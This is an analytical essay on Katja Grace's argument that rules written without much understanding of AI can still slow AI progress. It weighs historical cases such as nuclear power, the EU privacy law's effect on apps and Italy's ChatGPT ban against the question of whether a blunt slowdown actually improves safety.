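# "Obstruction doesn't need discernment": Katja Grace's argument that poorly aimed rules can still slow AI

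## What Grace argued and what she was answering

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) argued that people who do not understand AI can still slow it down by making rules about it. She made the argument under the heading "Obstruction doesn't need discernment". She was answering a common reason for giving up on regulation, the belief that officials and the public know too little about AI to restrain it usefully. Grace replied that slowing a broad field takes far less understanding than making it go well. Discernment here means the ability to tell dangerous AI work from harmless or useful AI work. A rule made without it is a blunt rule, which covers a broad area of activity without singling out the dangerous part. For example, a blunt rule might require every new AI model to wait a year for a permit.

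Researchers in the AI safety community take seriously the prospect that AI systems will become more capable than people, pursue goals that people would hate, and take control of the world or wipe humanity out. They distinguish capabilities work, which makes AI systems able to do more, from safety work, which tries to keep them from causing serious harm. By Grace's account, in late 2022 the people around her were putting their hopes in safety work. Many took care not to speed up capabilities work, but they dismissed the idea of actively slowing it down.

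Grace runs AI Impacts, a research project housed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk. She described the two as fairly separate in *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI and Whether the X-Risk Case Holds*, a Hear This Idea podcast interview from a few months after the post. AI Impacts studies large questions, such as whether advanced AI will arrive abruptly, often through smaller historical ones. Her example was how fast cotton gins improved, and whether Eli Whitney's was much better than earlier machines.

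### Eighteen reasons and no firm plan

On Twitter, Grace wrote that people had "like eighteen reasons" to dismiss slowing AI out of hand, and that she disputed them. The post itself lists three objections from the blogger Scott Alexander, seven she had heard elsewhere, and eight motives and habits of mind, some of which she thought less respectable. Alexander's objections were that slowing down would let less careful countries and companies win an arms race, that coordinating the whole world is wildly hard, and that agitating against capabilities researchers would betray friends whose goodwill matters for safety. The last of the other seven was that regulators are ignorant. The motives and habits of mind included the hope of living to enjoy what AI might bring, and a tendency to treat any regulation that misses some dangerous projects as worthless.

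Grace disputed all this without committing to a programme. She wrote that the naive first guess about trying to slow some AI research should be "a strong 'probably'", and closed by saying that she could go either way on whether any near-term measure was a good idea, though her tentative answer was yes. She argued more firmly that the people she was addressing had a double standard, because they made enormous efforts to overcome the enormous difficulties of technical safety but treated the difficulties of slowing AI as a reason to stop thinking about it. In the Hear This Idea interview she was still asking what a slowdown should look like, since delaying the start of training runs (the long computations that produce a model) is different from delaying the release of finished systems.

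"Slowing down dangerous AI", as she used the phrase, includes any of these:

1. reducing the general speed of AI progress, as would happen if funding for the whole field fell;
2. moving people and money from work that leads more directly to risky outcomes into other work;
3. halting whole categories of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe, which for some systems might mean never building them.

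Halting work in this way is closest to what later debates call a pause (a temporary halt to developing AI beyond some level) or a moratorium (a legal suspension of an activity for a set time or until a condition is met). Grace also had routes besides legislation in mind. Researchers could organise to refuse certain projects, laboratories could agree in advance on when to stop, chip makers could choose their customers, and journals could withhold details of results.

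The three meanings require different amounts of discernment. A fall in general funding requires none, but steering effort away from risky projects, or halting the dangerous kinds, requires someone to identify them. Grace's argument about ignorant regulators therefore fits a general slowdown best, and applying it to the other two needs further argument.

### The argument step by step

The objection is that regulators may be so ignorant about futuristic AI that they make the wrong rules and stubbornly keep them. If campaigners urge the public to worry, people may also worry imprecisely, demand remedies that do nothing, and draw attention away from the real disaster. Grace agreed that regulators were ignorant, and in her list of objections she said everyone was, because advanced AI did not yet exist. But she denied that this ignorance defeats efforts to slow AI.

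Grace started with ordinary government. She guessed that if the only goal is to slow a broad area of activity, ignorant regulations "do just fine at that every day", usually without anyone intending it. Her impression was that a usual result of botched regulation is that many things go "randomly slower than hoped".

She added, however, that speeding up one particular thing would be "a very different story", because that might require understanding it. A legislature that wanted AI to find new medicines sooner, for example, would need some idea of what holds the research back, whereas it could delay AI in general even with rules that got the dates, definitions and thresholds wrong.

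Grace argued that social opposition works the same way. People can seriously impair the rise of genetic engineering by disliking it, even if none of them knows how it works. She conceded that they might not undermine the technology as efficiently as they would like, but said that disliking everything in the vicinity still "does go a long way".

Grace said both examples hold because a thing can be dysfunctional in many more ways than it can be functional. Wrecking a car, a country or a conversation takes much less knowledge than keeping it in good order. Returning to AI, she wrote that she "tentatively" expected even poorly aimed efforts to slow things broadly in the vicinity of AI progress to slow AI progress on net.

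Grace's hedges should be taken at face value. She presents her factual claim about regulation as "my guess" and "my impression," and the passage contains no data, though elsewhere in the post she lists technologies she thinks caution has held back, including nuclear energy and human cloning. With "on net," she concedes that some badly aimed efforts might speed AI up.

The objection was originally that ignorant regulators would fail to "bring about desired outcomes", but Grace answered for only one such outcome, slowness. She has not yet answered someone who wants AI that works safely, since a safe system has to run well. She also only partly answers the half of the objection about the public. The case of genetic engineering suggests that vague dislike can obstruct a field, but it does not address the fear that a public campaigning about the wrong danger will use up the attention and political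 effort needed for the right one.

### Three claims

It is easy to read more into the passage than Grace put there, because three different claims sit close together:

1. Blunt rules slow the field they cover.
2. Blunt rules slow dangerous AI on net.
3. The slowing makes the world safer.

Nearly all of the passage supports the claim that blunt rules slow a field. Grace addresses dangerous AI only in the closing sentence, where she writes about AI progress in general, having already counted slowing that progress as one way to slow dangerous AI. This step assumes that dangerous AI work shares in the general delay, which is plausible if the delay falls more or less at random but less plausible if the affected developers can respond. They may move restricted work to places, firms or methods that the rule does not reach (displacement), and the most determined and best-funded projects may be the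 most able to do so.

Grace's case that slower AI is safer comes from other parts of the post, chiefly a section titled "Buying time is big". She began there from the pessimistic premise that huge efforts might delay AI by only a couple of years. That figure reflects an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, that if the leading laboratories held back, others would reach the same point a year or two later. Grace thought even that delay could well be worth the effort.

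Grace argued that even a year's delay would help, partly because safety research and policy work make some progress each year. A year also gives the world eight billion extra person-years, and only a tiny fraction of that time has to go to something useful. Geopolitics changes often, so if the main obstacle is an inability to coordinate with certain groups, each extra year is another chance for that to change. Public opinion can also change quickly, as it did in February 2020 at the start of the pandemic, so people might be persuaded during a one-year delay to grant a longer one. Even if none of this helped, she preferred doom after a couple of years of random events to doom today. She also doubted that the delay would be so short, because she thought regulation or general distaste often sets things back by much more than a year or two.

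These reasons apply even if the delay comes from a poorly designed rule. But they depend on useful work continuing in the meantime, so a blunt rule that stopped safety research along with everything else would lose much of the benefit.

They would also count for little if restraint merely let a reckless rival finish first, so Grace spent a good part of the post on the arms race. She used a toy game in which two players each decide whether to build. Building uses up one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other, so building is always the better choice. She then supposed that any building at all brings a 50% chance of destroying everything, in which case each player loses ten. Building alone is now worth −1 in expectation, because the possible gain and loss of ten cancel, leaving only the unit used to build. If neither builds, each gets 0, and if the rival builds, joining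 in is worth −6 and staying out −10. Each player therefore does best by copying the other.

Which game the players are in depends on the chance of destruction. With these payoffs, a player whose rival abstains does better by building only if that chance is below 45%, while a player whose rival builds does better by building as long as it is below 90%. Between those figures, a restriction in one country leaves both sides better off if the rival matches it. If the rival does not, the restrained country ends up worse off than it would have by racing. Grace said the parameters were made up. She concluded that it is far from obvious that AI developers are in an arms race at all, or that going faster would be the right response if they were.

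Grace also considered the opposite view, that faster progress now might be safer. Building AI systems as soon as they are feasible may make progress smoother, so that no single party gets far ahead and people are less often surprised by what the systems can do. A related fear is that restrictions create an overhang, a stock of unused computing power or methods that allows a sudden jump once the restrictions end. Safety research may also be more productive when there are more advanced systems to study. In that case, if AI can be slowed only by a limited amount, it would be better to save the slowing for later. Grace knew of no decisive analysis of these considerations and did not attempt one. Her impression was that they "could basically all go either way".

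### An earlier proposal for overregulation

Earlier in 2022, a user of LessWrong, an online forum where much of the AI safety community debates, had already proposed making AI rules burdensome on purpose. The post, *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy*, appeared under the name Norman Borlaug. ("Alignment" is the part of safety work concerned with giving AI systems the goals people intend.) In a section titled "Slow down AI with stupid regulations", the user observed that modern societies are very good at producing rules that stifle things, and suggested using that skill on AI.

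The plan was meant to buy time for alignment research. Lobbyists would get Congress to create a committee on "AI bias and public welfare", and nearly every state-of-the-art model would need its approval before deployment. Academic researchers would have to show a review board that their systems would cause no harm before they could publish, and the board would add requirements whenever something went wrong and embarrassed the university. A publicity campaign would dwell on biased systems and lost jobs, and would include a television interview with the family of a man who turned to fentanyl after losing his job to AI. Campaigners would use each AI accident to press for more bureaucracy.

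Some readers objected that this was dishonest, and that a group campaigning for rules on grounds it does not really hold will lose people's trust. On a sister forum, people replying to Borlaug's proposal warned that responsible developers are the most likely to comply with heavy regulation, and so would fall behind the others.

About a year later, a LessWrong reader gave a different reply, arguing that heavy regulation needed no such push. Most people do not want AI to upend their lives, the reader wrote, and will demand rules once they think it is about to. They will see it coming, because AI will grow more powerful over years and in public view. Governments can also restrict AI fairly easily in the short term, because progress depends on large computing budgets, big AI supercomputers are easy to monitor, and few companies make the chips. If rules are coming anyway, the reader argued, effort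 should go into making them thoughtful, and locking in stupid ones could make matters worse. Matthew Barnett (2023) made a similar case at greater length in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*. He pointed to President Biden's executive order on AI safety as a clear sign that society would take the problem seriously, and urged people worried about AI to work more on the quality of regulation than on getting any at all.

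By then the proposal's author had moved in the same direction. Looking back a year after writing *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy*, the author recalled having been in a rather emotional state at the time, and now preferred to require that new systems be reasonably interpretable (open to human understanding of how they work) and pass a set of safety benchmarks. Eventually there might also be a hard cap on the computing power used to train a model, lowered over time to offset better algorithms. Regulators would need a good deal of discernment to write the interpretability and benchmark requirements.

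Grace's claim is more modest than the original proposal. She argued only that if regulators or the public get involved and understand little, their efforts will probably slow AI anyway. She did not recommend bad rules or campaigning on grounds other than one's own. She thought ordinary people could readily understand the real worry, and reported that the strangers she talked to were sometimes fairly worried too. Borlaug's committee was also less blunt than the word "stupid" suggests. Its remit was frontier AI (the most capable systems at a given time), and someone who knew where the danger lay had chosen that target. Had Congress created the committee, the result would therefore have been weak evidence about rules written by people who do not know where to aim.

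## Why slowing a field takes less knowledge than steering it

Suppose a project needs ten inputs, such as permits, parts and specialist staff, and its team seeks all ten at once. Nine take six months to arrive and the tenth takes twelve, so work can begin after a year. An official who knows nothing about the project picks one input at random and holds it up for an extra year. Work then begins after 24 months if that was the slow input and after 18 if it wasn't, so the project is at least six months late. Now suppose an equally ignorant official wants to help, and halves the waiting time for one input picked at random. Nine times out of ten this achieves nothing, because the team is still waiting for the slow input. An official therefore needs to know which input is slowest to speed the project up reliably, but not to delay it.

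Hunt (2020) made one half of this argument about AI, that speeding it up takes well-designed rules. Writing in *Fortune*, Hunt, then a research analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, advised business leaders to work on such rules and worry less about new rules slowing AI in fields such as aviation and health care.

The obstructer's advantage has limits, though. If the first official had held up a random input for only three months, the project would have started on time nine times out of ten, because the nine faster inputs had six months to spare. A delay that short matters only if it hits the slowest input, and finding that input takes the same knowledge the helper lacked. A rule that delays all ten inputs by three months doesn't require that knowledge, because it delays the project by three months whichever input is slowest. The team may also find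 a substitute for whatever the official blocks, and then the delay lasts only as long as the switch takes. A limit on new data centers, for example, slows AI only to the extent that developers are short of computing power and cannot get it elsewhere.

### How a rule turns into delay

Rules can slow a field most obviously by making people spend time on compliance. Grace had just run a survey of machine learning researchers when she wrote her post, and she guessed that European privacy rules and ethics review had accounted for "maybe more than half" of the project's effort. She acknowledged that she might have misunderstood the rules, but misunderstanding a rule can also take up time.

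App developers reported similar burdens after the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law, took effect in May 2018. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, surveyed 650 German developers about the law in October 2019. Administrative burdens troubled 85% of them, and 48% mentioned extra costs. In addition, 36% said they did not know the law's details well enough, which suggests that legal uncertainty is a second way rules can slow a field. One developer had withdrawn several small apps because the legal situation was so unclear. Such a developer may give up a product that the law would have allowed.

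A rule can also lower the money people expect to make. Among developers who earned money from advertising, 38% said their revenue had fallen under GDPR. In Janßen and colleagues' model, a developer launches an app if its expected revenue exceeds the cost of developing it. GDPR raised the cost and lowered the revenue, so some apps that would have been worth building no longer were. Launches can also fall before a law takes effect, because developers anticipate it.

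In December 2022, two readers argued about whether the same logic applies to AI if a government restricts only the release of finished systems, after peterhartree shared Grace's post on the Effective Altruism Forum (*Katja Grace*, 2022). Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy research at OpenAI, did not count every restraint on deployment as slowing AI. By that phrase he meant reducing the rate at which capabilities improve, whether or not anyone deploys the systems. Seo Sanghyeon replied that less deployment would mean less funding and therefore slower improvement, and asked Brundage which step was wrong.

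Brundage answered that both links were weak. He said computing had become cheaper mostly because of general progress in chips, helped by spending on video games and by more ordinary AI products such as machine translation. He also said investment in new algorithms was only somewhat tied to releasing the most powerful models. DeepMind, his example, had been useful to Google through fairly specialised work such as speech synthesis. He added several times that this might change as more companies deployed powerful language models. It has changed a good deal, since the leading laboratories now sell access to their strongest models, and I expect Seo's chain to hold better today than it did then.

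Stigma can slow a field without any law. Grace expected that if people broadly condemned AI progress, this would affect job choices and laboratory policies, and that some people would avoid the work even if they weren't worried themselves. Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, may be an example. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, wrote in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that no law explicitly forbids it but that opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even research. Nobody in this debate has measured how many recruits a field loses to stigma.

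### Nuclear power

In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission forecast that nuclear plants would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. They have supplied about 20% since the late 1980s. Heninger's *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) covers this history in detail.

Opposition to nuclear power began locally. In the early 1960s protesters stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco, and similar protests spread and led to national organisations. These never defeated nuclear power outright in national politics, even after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, but federal regulators kept tightening safety rules. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Heninger thought that rule changes made during construction were especially damaging. Eventually utilities stopped ordering plants.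 By Heatmap's count, the United States has completed three reactors this century, in 2016, 2023 and 2024, and a new project can wait almost a decade for its operating licence.

Heninger estimated that the slowdown deprives the United States of tens of billions of dollars a year, and causes thousands or tens of thousands of early deaths, because the country burns fossil fuels in place of the nuclear power it might have had. The figures depend on his assumption that nuclear could have supplied another fifth of US electricity. Even a much smaller loss would show that a valuable technology can stall for decades in a rich country.

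American rules also seem to have affected other countries. Heninger noted that countries still building reactors use designs from before 1970. For example, an experimental molten salt reactor in China follows one that ran at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, from 1965 to 1969. He argued that innovation in an industry usually happens in one or a few cities, and that if regulation destroys such a cluster, it does not typically reappear abroad. A reader of the newsletter Roots of Progress doubted that the US regulator was mainly to blame, since companies could have built cheap plants just across the Mexican border and sold the power back. The same discussion includes a possible answer from the energy analyst Gordon MacKerron, who wrote in 1992 that once safety standards rise in a technology's home country, other countries find it hard to defend lower ones.

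That pressure cannot have been overwhelming. France gets 70% of its electricity from nuclear power, and South Korea has built reactors for about a quarter of the American cost. The Korean figure suggests that reactors need not be so expensive, but it does not show that regulation is why American ones are. Interest rates also rose in the 1970s, which hurts plants that incur most of their costs before they sell any power, and demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had planned for. *Who Killed Nuclear Energy* also looks at the role of the utilities, which were investor-owned companies with regulated monopolies. The ninefold rise in cost therefore can't be attributed to the rules alone.

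This case is also an imperfect fit for Grace's argument because the American regulators were specialists. Their record shows that rules can stall a field, but not that rules written by people who know little about it can. Heninger was unsure whether the rules tightened because the regulator had little incentive to get plants built, or because activists wanted to slow construction and knew how. Italy is a better fit. In 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, Italians voted on three technical questions about nuclear power, and the anti-nuclear side won each with 70–80% of the vote. Italy had shut all four of its plants by 1990. When a later government planned new ones, 94% of voters rejected the plan in 2011, shortly after the Fukushima accident. Few of those voters can have known much about reactor design, but they could obstruct nuclear power without that knowledge.

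### Vaccines and crops

One of Grace's medical examples is the US Food and Drug Administration's ban on human trials of vaccines against the bacterium strep A. By her account, the ban lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Those deaths suggest how valuable a vaccine might have been, but not how much harm the ban did, because nobody knows when researchers would have found one that worked. The ban also stopped only one kind of trial for one disease, and the people who wrote it knew what they were stopping.

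She gave no figure for genetically modified food. Public dislike has kept most such crops out of European fields, but farmers in the United States and Brazil plant them on a huge scale, so the delay varies greatly by country. Covid-19 vaccines offer a partial contrast. Heninger pointed out that Russia and China loosened their requirements and approved vaccines before Western countries did, but that their vaccines worked less well. He attributed this to the best medical research still being in the West.

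### Apps after the EU's privacy law

The GDPR is a cleaner test than any of these, because researchers could count products before and after a known date. Lawmakers wanted to protect personal data and did not object to apps themselves, so any slowdown was unintended, like those Grace thought regulators cause every day.

Janßen and colleagues collected quarterly data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. New apps often took months to appear in the data, which could have made recent launches look rarer than they were. To correct for this, they compared only apps first seen within the same number of quarters after launch. About a third of existing apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and new launches fell by 47.2%.

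Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) disputed the first of these figures. Google had announced in December 2017 that it would require apps to meet newer technical standards, and it was removing old and poor-quality ones. Its store lost 116,654 apps on one day in late March 2018, two months before the law took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, had no comparable drop in its total. Google's own removals may therefore explain much of the loss attributed to the law.

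This criticism applies less to the fall in launches. The Oxford researchers suggested that Google's stricter review could account for some of it, but launches on Apple's store also fell by about half, which Google's policies cannot explain. The evidence is still not conclusive, because the law covers any firm that handles the data of people in the EU, wherever the firm is based, so there was no large group of unaffected developers for comparison.

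The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the number of launches. Developers could not tell in advance which apps would succeed, so the law stopped apps that would have succeeded along with those that would have failed. If nobody can tell important AI research from unimportant research beforehand, an obstacle may likewise slow both about equally, which fits Grace's idea that botched regulation makes things *randomly* slower. That seems a fair guess for small exploratory projects but a poor one for a large training run, whose backers know they are building something powerful.

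### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, then about four months old, over privacy concerns. The authority lifted the block at the end of the month, after OpenAI responded to them.

In the earliest study, the ban appeared to have a large effect. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) followed over 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a finished piece of software on a given day fell by about 50% during the first two business days, then recovered. Italians also looked for ways around the block. Google searches about virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day. Use of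 Tor bridges, a harder-to-detect way into an anonymising network, rose by about 9% over the week.

Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered more than 36,000 users and added Spain to the comparison. It found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, though Italians did close fewer issues (reported bugs and requests). Less experienced programmers became more productive. They were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two business days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspected that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code that they could not easily spot.

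An earlier study of Italy's ChatGPT ban compared only four working days before the ban with four after it. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, argued that this was too short for work that goes through rounds of design, testing and feedback. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for four months and found that losing ChatGPT cut productivity by 6.4% and the uptake of new programming languages by 8.4%.

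I put most weight on the longer study, which found a real but modest loss. The ten-input example predicts roughly this when the blocked input has substitutes, and programmers had one in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology that stayed available throughout. However, all three papers describe programmers who lost a tool, and none measured whether the ban slowed the development of AI. We also can't infer much from the size of the loss about a similar ban today, because programmers now depend on AI far more.

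### Remembered cases, and rules that never pass

Most of the historical examples come from people who went looking for slowed technologies. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, described the AI Impacts project behind Heninger's case studies as a search for cases in which someone had a strong incentive to pursue a technology but held back or hesitated. Examples collected this way can show that restraint is possible, but not how often attempts at restraint fail, because the failures are not included. Grace's claim that delay is "a usual outcome" of botched regulation is about frequency, so these examples cannot establish it. Heninger acknowledged that most technologies face neither bans nor stifling rules.

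Slow progress is also common when nobody is obstructing anything. Grace mentioned that Alexander Fleming noticed mould's effect on bacteria in 1928, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, though bacterial disease was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. She took this as evidence that economic forces are weaker than people think. Because such delays happen without obstruction, it is also easy to blame a rule for a delay that would have happened anyway. The app and ChatGPT studies are less prone to both problems because they started from a rule and measured what followed. Their results are consistent with Grace's argument, but they cover only two rules, and one of those had a small effect.

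Getting a rule passed is a separate problem. Grace quoted Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who expected attempts to slow AI through regulation to fail because politicians, voters and businesses like research that creates jobs and cures diseases. She thought her list of slowed technologies showed otherwise. A LessWrong reader of *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* thought AI would be harder to restrain than nuclear power had been, since a company can train and release a system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later. Heninger did not think bans happen by default either, and wrote that the ones that work come from a concerted effort.

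This objection narrows Grace's argument without refuting it. She describes what happens once ignorant people obstruct a field, and assumes that they succeed in obstructing it. The protesters at Bodega Bay didn't need to master reactor physics, but someone had to know how to organise a town and then a national movement. Supporters of a rule also have to defend it after it passes, against companies with money at stake and a better grasp of the details. Those companies may also have AI to help them comply. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) discussed O'Keefe and Frazier's argument that AI systems can automate many compliance tasks. If that argument is right, paperwork will slow AI developers less than it slowed the makers of phone apps.

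## Whether a blunt slowdown makes AI safer

A rule that slows all AI work also slows safety work, so the extra time may bring little extra safety. Some invented figures illustrate how the two effects combine. Suppose AI becomes dangerous once developers have done 10 units of capabilities work, and they do 2 units a year. It would then become dangerous after five years. If safety researchers do 3 units a year, they will have done 15 by then.

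Now suppose a blunt rule cuts capabilities work by 20%, to 1.6 units a year, which puts danger off until 6.25 years. The safety work done by then depends on how much the rule cuts that too:

| Cut in safety work | Safety units done by 6.25 years | Safety units done by year 6, if a rival gets there first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.9 | 16.2 |
| 20% | 15 | 14.4 |
| 40% | 11.25 | 10.8 |

If the rule cuts capabilities work by a fraction *c* and safety work by a fraction *s*, the total in the middle column is 15 × (1 − *s*) ÷ (1 − *c*). Equal cuts cancel out, whatever their size. A rule that halved both kinds of work would double the wait to ten years and still leave 15 units. A rule increases the safety work done before danger arrives only if it cuts capabilities work by a larger fraction than safety work.

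However, some of the benefits Grace expected from delay require only time. Voters and governments would have an extra 1.25 years to change their minds with either the equal cuts or the 40% cut, though with the 40% cut a quarter less safety work would get done.

The last column adds a less careful developer that the rule does not cover and that would reach the dangerous point in year 6. The delay shrinks to one year, and the rival now gets there first, perhaps without using any of the safety work. A milder rule that cut capabilities work by 15% would have done better, because the more careful developers would have arrived after about 5.9 years, just ahead of the rival. But regulators would have to know how far behind the rival was to pick that figure.

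### Whether safety work slows more

In *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn told four short stories about regulation going wrong. In one, a government agency refuses to approve a company's new model because it has become slightly worse at recognising people with facial tattoos or heavy piercings. Alice, who works on the company's safety team, thinks this hardly matters and wants to keep investigating capabilities that worry her. Her manager knows the rules are out of date, but tells her she will lose her job unless she works only on getting approval.

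In another story, a group cannot get permission to use enough computing power for a harmless experiment on how models work inside. Large AI companies and defence contractors get permission easily, because officials designed the forms around requests like theirs. 1a3orn compared this to an American environmental law whose exemptions, as enforced, speed up oil and gas projects but not many similar renewable projects.

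1a3orn meant the stories to illustrate patterns, and strongly expected more than one of those patterns to appear under heavy regulation. The stories don't show how large the effect would be. A company can hire extra staff to deal with the agency, and it earns nothing from a model that is waiting for approval, which may slow the next one. Still, the worry about Alice seems well founded for laws that demand a safety sign-off, because managers will probably give the paperwork to the safety team. A limit on new data centers would not take up that team's time in the same way.

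A blunt slowdown might leave safety researchers with less computing power. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but was writing for himself, considers human alignment researchers too scarce and slow. He puts much of his hope in AI systems that do alignment research. Those systems need a lot of computing power, and the researchers need access to capable models, so he wants any restriction to provide for both. A flat cap on computing would therefore hinder safety work more now than it would have when people did nearly all of it.

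The people who most fear AI may have the least reason to mind a blunt rule that also stops safety research. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, want to use a long halt to make people more intelligent, and then have those people solve alignment. If they are right that today's researchers can't solve it, stopping current safety research gives up little.

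### Displacement to less careful developers

1a3orn's third story begins with a hit film in which AI kills everyone. Out of fear, the United States shuts down its AI laboratories and bans connecting more than a handful of advanced chips. Some researchers leave for India and Australia, and work continues in China and elsewhere. Within one to four years, the world is in the same position as before, except that the research is more spread out and has moved to countries less concerned about safety. The safety work Americans did on weak systems in the meantime is nearly useless.

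Work can also move between companies in the same country. A commenter on Grace's post feared that public pressure would lead to limits on companies that say they are building AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can). Such limits would bind the companies with safety teams but miss those that say they are only building powerful tools. A blunter rule, such as a limit on everyone's computing power, would work better because it applies whatever a company calls its product.

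Developers may also change their methods. Another reader guessed, without much confidence, that a ban on training runs costing over $10 million would bring AGI slightly closer, because researchers would work on better algorithms instead of larger runs. If that is right, a rule could slow the activity it covers and still speed up dangerous AI.

In the fourth story, a law forbids anyone to train large models without a licence, which makes all the useful open-source models illegal. Customers then have to buy from a few large firms, whose profits double. Those firms could spend the money on capabilities work, but an industry with few firms is also easier to slow later. Grace guessed that convincing the ten most relevant AI lab leaders of the danger would produce a decent slowdown, though she said she had little evidence for this.

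Grace also had reason to doubt that the rest of the world would race ahead. Countries with different cultures have often become cautious about the same technologies. For example, hardly anyone pursues the genetic modification of human beings, though it might make a country more competitive and she knew of no explicit agreement between countries not to do it. China imprisoned a man who edited the genes of babies.

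She also built a spreadsheet model in which two players divide their effort between safety and capabilities, and each benefits from part of the other's safety work. In one example, your rival puts everything into capabilities and is somewhat more likely than you to use AGI badly. Your best choice in the model is still to put everything into safety, although this lowers your chance of building AGI first from 50% to zero. The example assumes that your rival benefits from half of your safety work, and that unaligned AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking the world into something mediocre.

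This result weakens the displacement objection less than it might seem to. It depends on your having to give up safety to win, and on your rival using what you learn. In the calculation above, the careful developers were going to do their safety work anyway. If the rule cuts that work by 20% and the rival uses half of what they produce, the rival builds with about 7 units of safety work, whereas the careful developers would have built with 15. Grace called her models flawed, and her main point was that the right speed depends on many uncertain quantities.

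One of those quantities is the size of the lead. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that it was unclear which developer was ahead, and that any lead was a few months. If the rival in the calculation were three months behind instead of a year, a rule that didn't cover it could delay danger by at most three months. A rule that covers only some of the leading developers therefore delays danger very little, however strict it is.

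### Overhang and the timing of a delay

Grace gave several reasons why faster progress now might be safer. One was that the money available for hardware might grow by a fixed amount each year whatever anyone does. In that case, pushing ahead now would force slower progress later, so powerful AI would arrive no sooner, but people would have longer to study systems close to it. She thought this plausible but, like the other reasons, not decisive.

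Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year, and a government freezes the size of training runs for three years. When the freeze ends, developers have eight times as many chips as when it began, and they may make three years' worth of progress in a few months. Society would have no chance to get used to the systems in between. This overhang is largest when a rule stops only training while chip production and work on algorithms continue. A cap on chip production would leave a much smaller stock. So would a rule that hampered chips, algorithms and training together, which is why here, too, bluntness can be an advantage.

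In *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, the AI safety company Conjecture replied to people who would avoid overhangs by getting as much as possible out of existing AI systems now. Conjecture argued that progress grows exponentially, so even a small increase early on can bring the first lethal AGI much closer. It added that if every alignment researcher made an exception for their own work, the exceptions would soon add up. The same reasoning implies that a small early slowdown could delay lethal AGI substantially. This holds if advances in AI research speed up further research, but not if the pace depends mainly on something the rule doesn't affect, such as the growing supply of chips.

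Bostrom asked how long people alive today should want to wait for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might be able to cure most of what kills them. He assumed that people have 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if superintelligence went well. Under those assumptions, launching at once gives people more expected years of life than never launching, unless the chance of annihilation is above 97%.

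Usually, though, the choice is between launching now and launching later, and the best choice can depend heavily on the pace of safety work. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the formula in Bostrom's basic timing model gives a best wait of about eight months. If a blunt rule hampered safety research so that the risk fell by only a twentieth each year, it would be best not to wait at all. With a starting risk of 50%, however, the best wait is about nine years in both cases. The damage a rule does to safety research can therefore determine whether waiting is worthwhile when the risk is moderate, but make little difference when it is high.

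In a fuller version of the model, Bostrom assumed that safety work goes fastest just after an AGI-level system exists, because researchers can then test the system itself and use it in their work. He expected very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about another year. He advised reaching an AGI-level system quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. By this reasoning, a blunt rule passed today would delay AI when delay is least useful.

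Carlsmith thought leaving future people out of such a calculation was a glaring moral omission. He also thought Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5% was too high. He estimated that 0.75% of people die each year, and that the yearly risk of a catastrophe that ends or permanently cripples civilisation, from causes other than AI, is about 0.1%. On these figures, another year's delay is worth it if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thought this would be easy to achieve for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

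Cutting a 20% risk by a twentieth in the first year would lower it to 19%, so by these figures even a slowdown that hampered safety research could be worth having. But Carlsmith was describing an ideal slowdown that people could start and stop rationally and that had no other side effects.

### The loss of harmless AI

Grace denied that opposing AGI makes someone a Luddite. She argued that some technologies are better than others, and that a person who leaves a world-destroying one out of their picture of the future is no more a Luddite than someone who refuses radioactive toothpaste. A LessWrong commenter thought this conflicted with her argument about obstruction. If regulators cannot tell dangerous AI from the rest, the commenter argued, they will hold back good technologies along with bad ones, which is much closer to Luddism, does more harm, and gives people better reasons to oppose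 the rules. The commenter still thought this might be worth it to avoid extinction.

The conflict would disappear if regulators could easily pick out the dangerous work, but the commenter noted that Grace had not argued they could. Singling out a line of research might also backfire, because explaining why it could transform the world advertises it to ambitious people. The commenter thought this had already happened with AGI.

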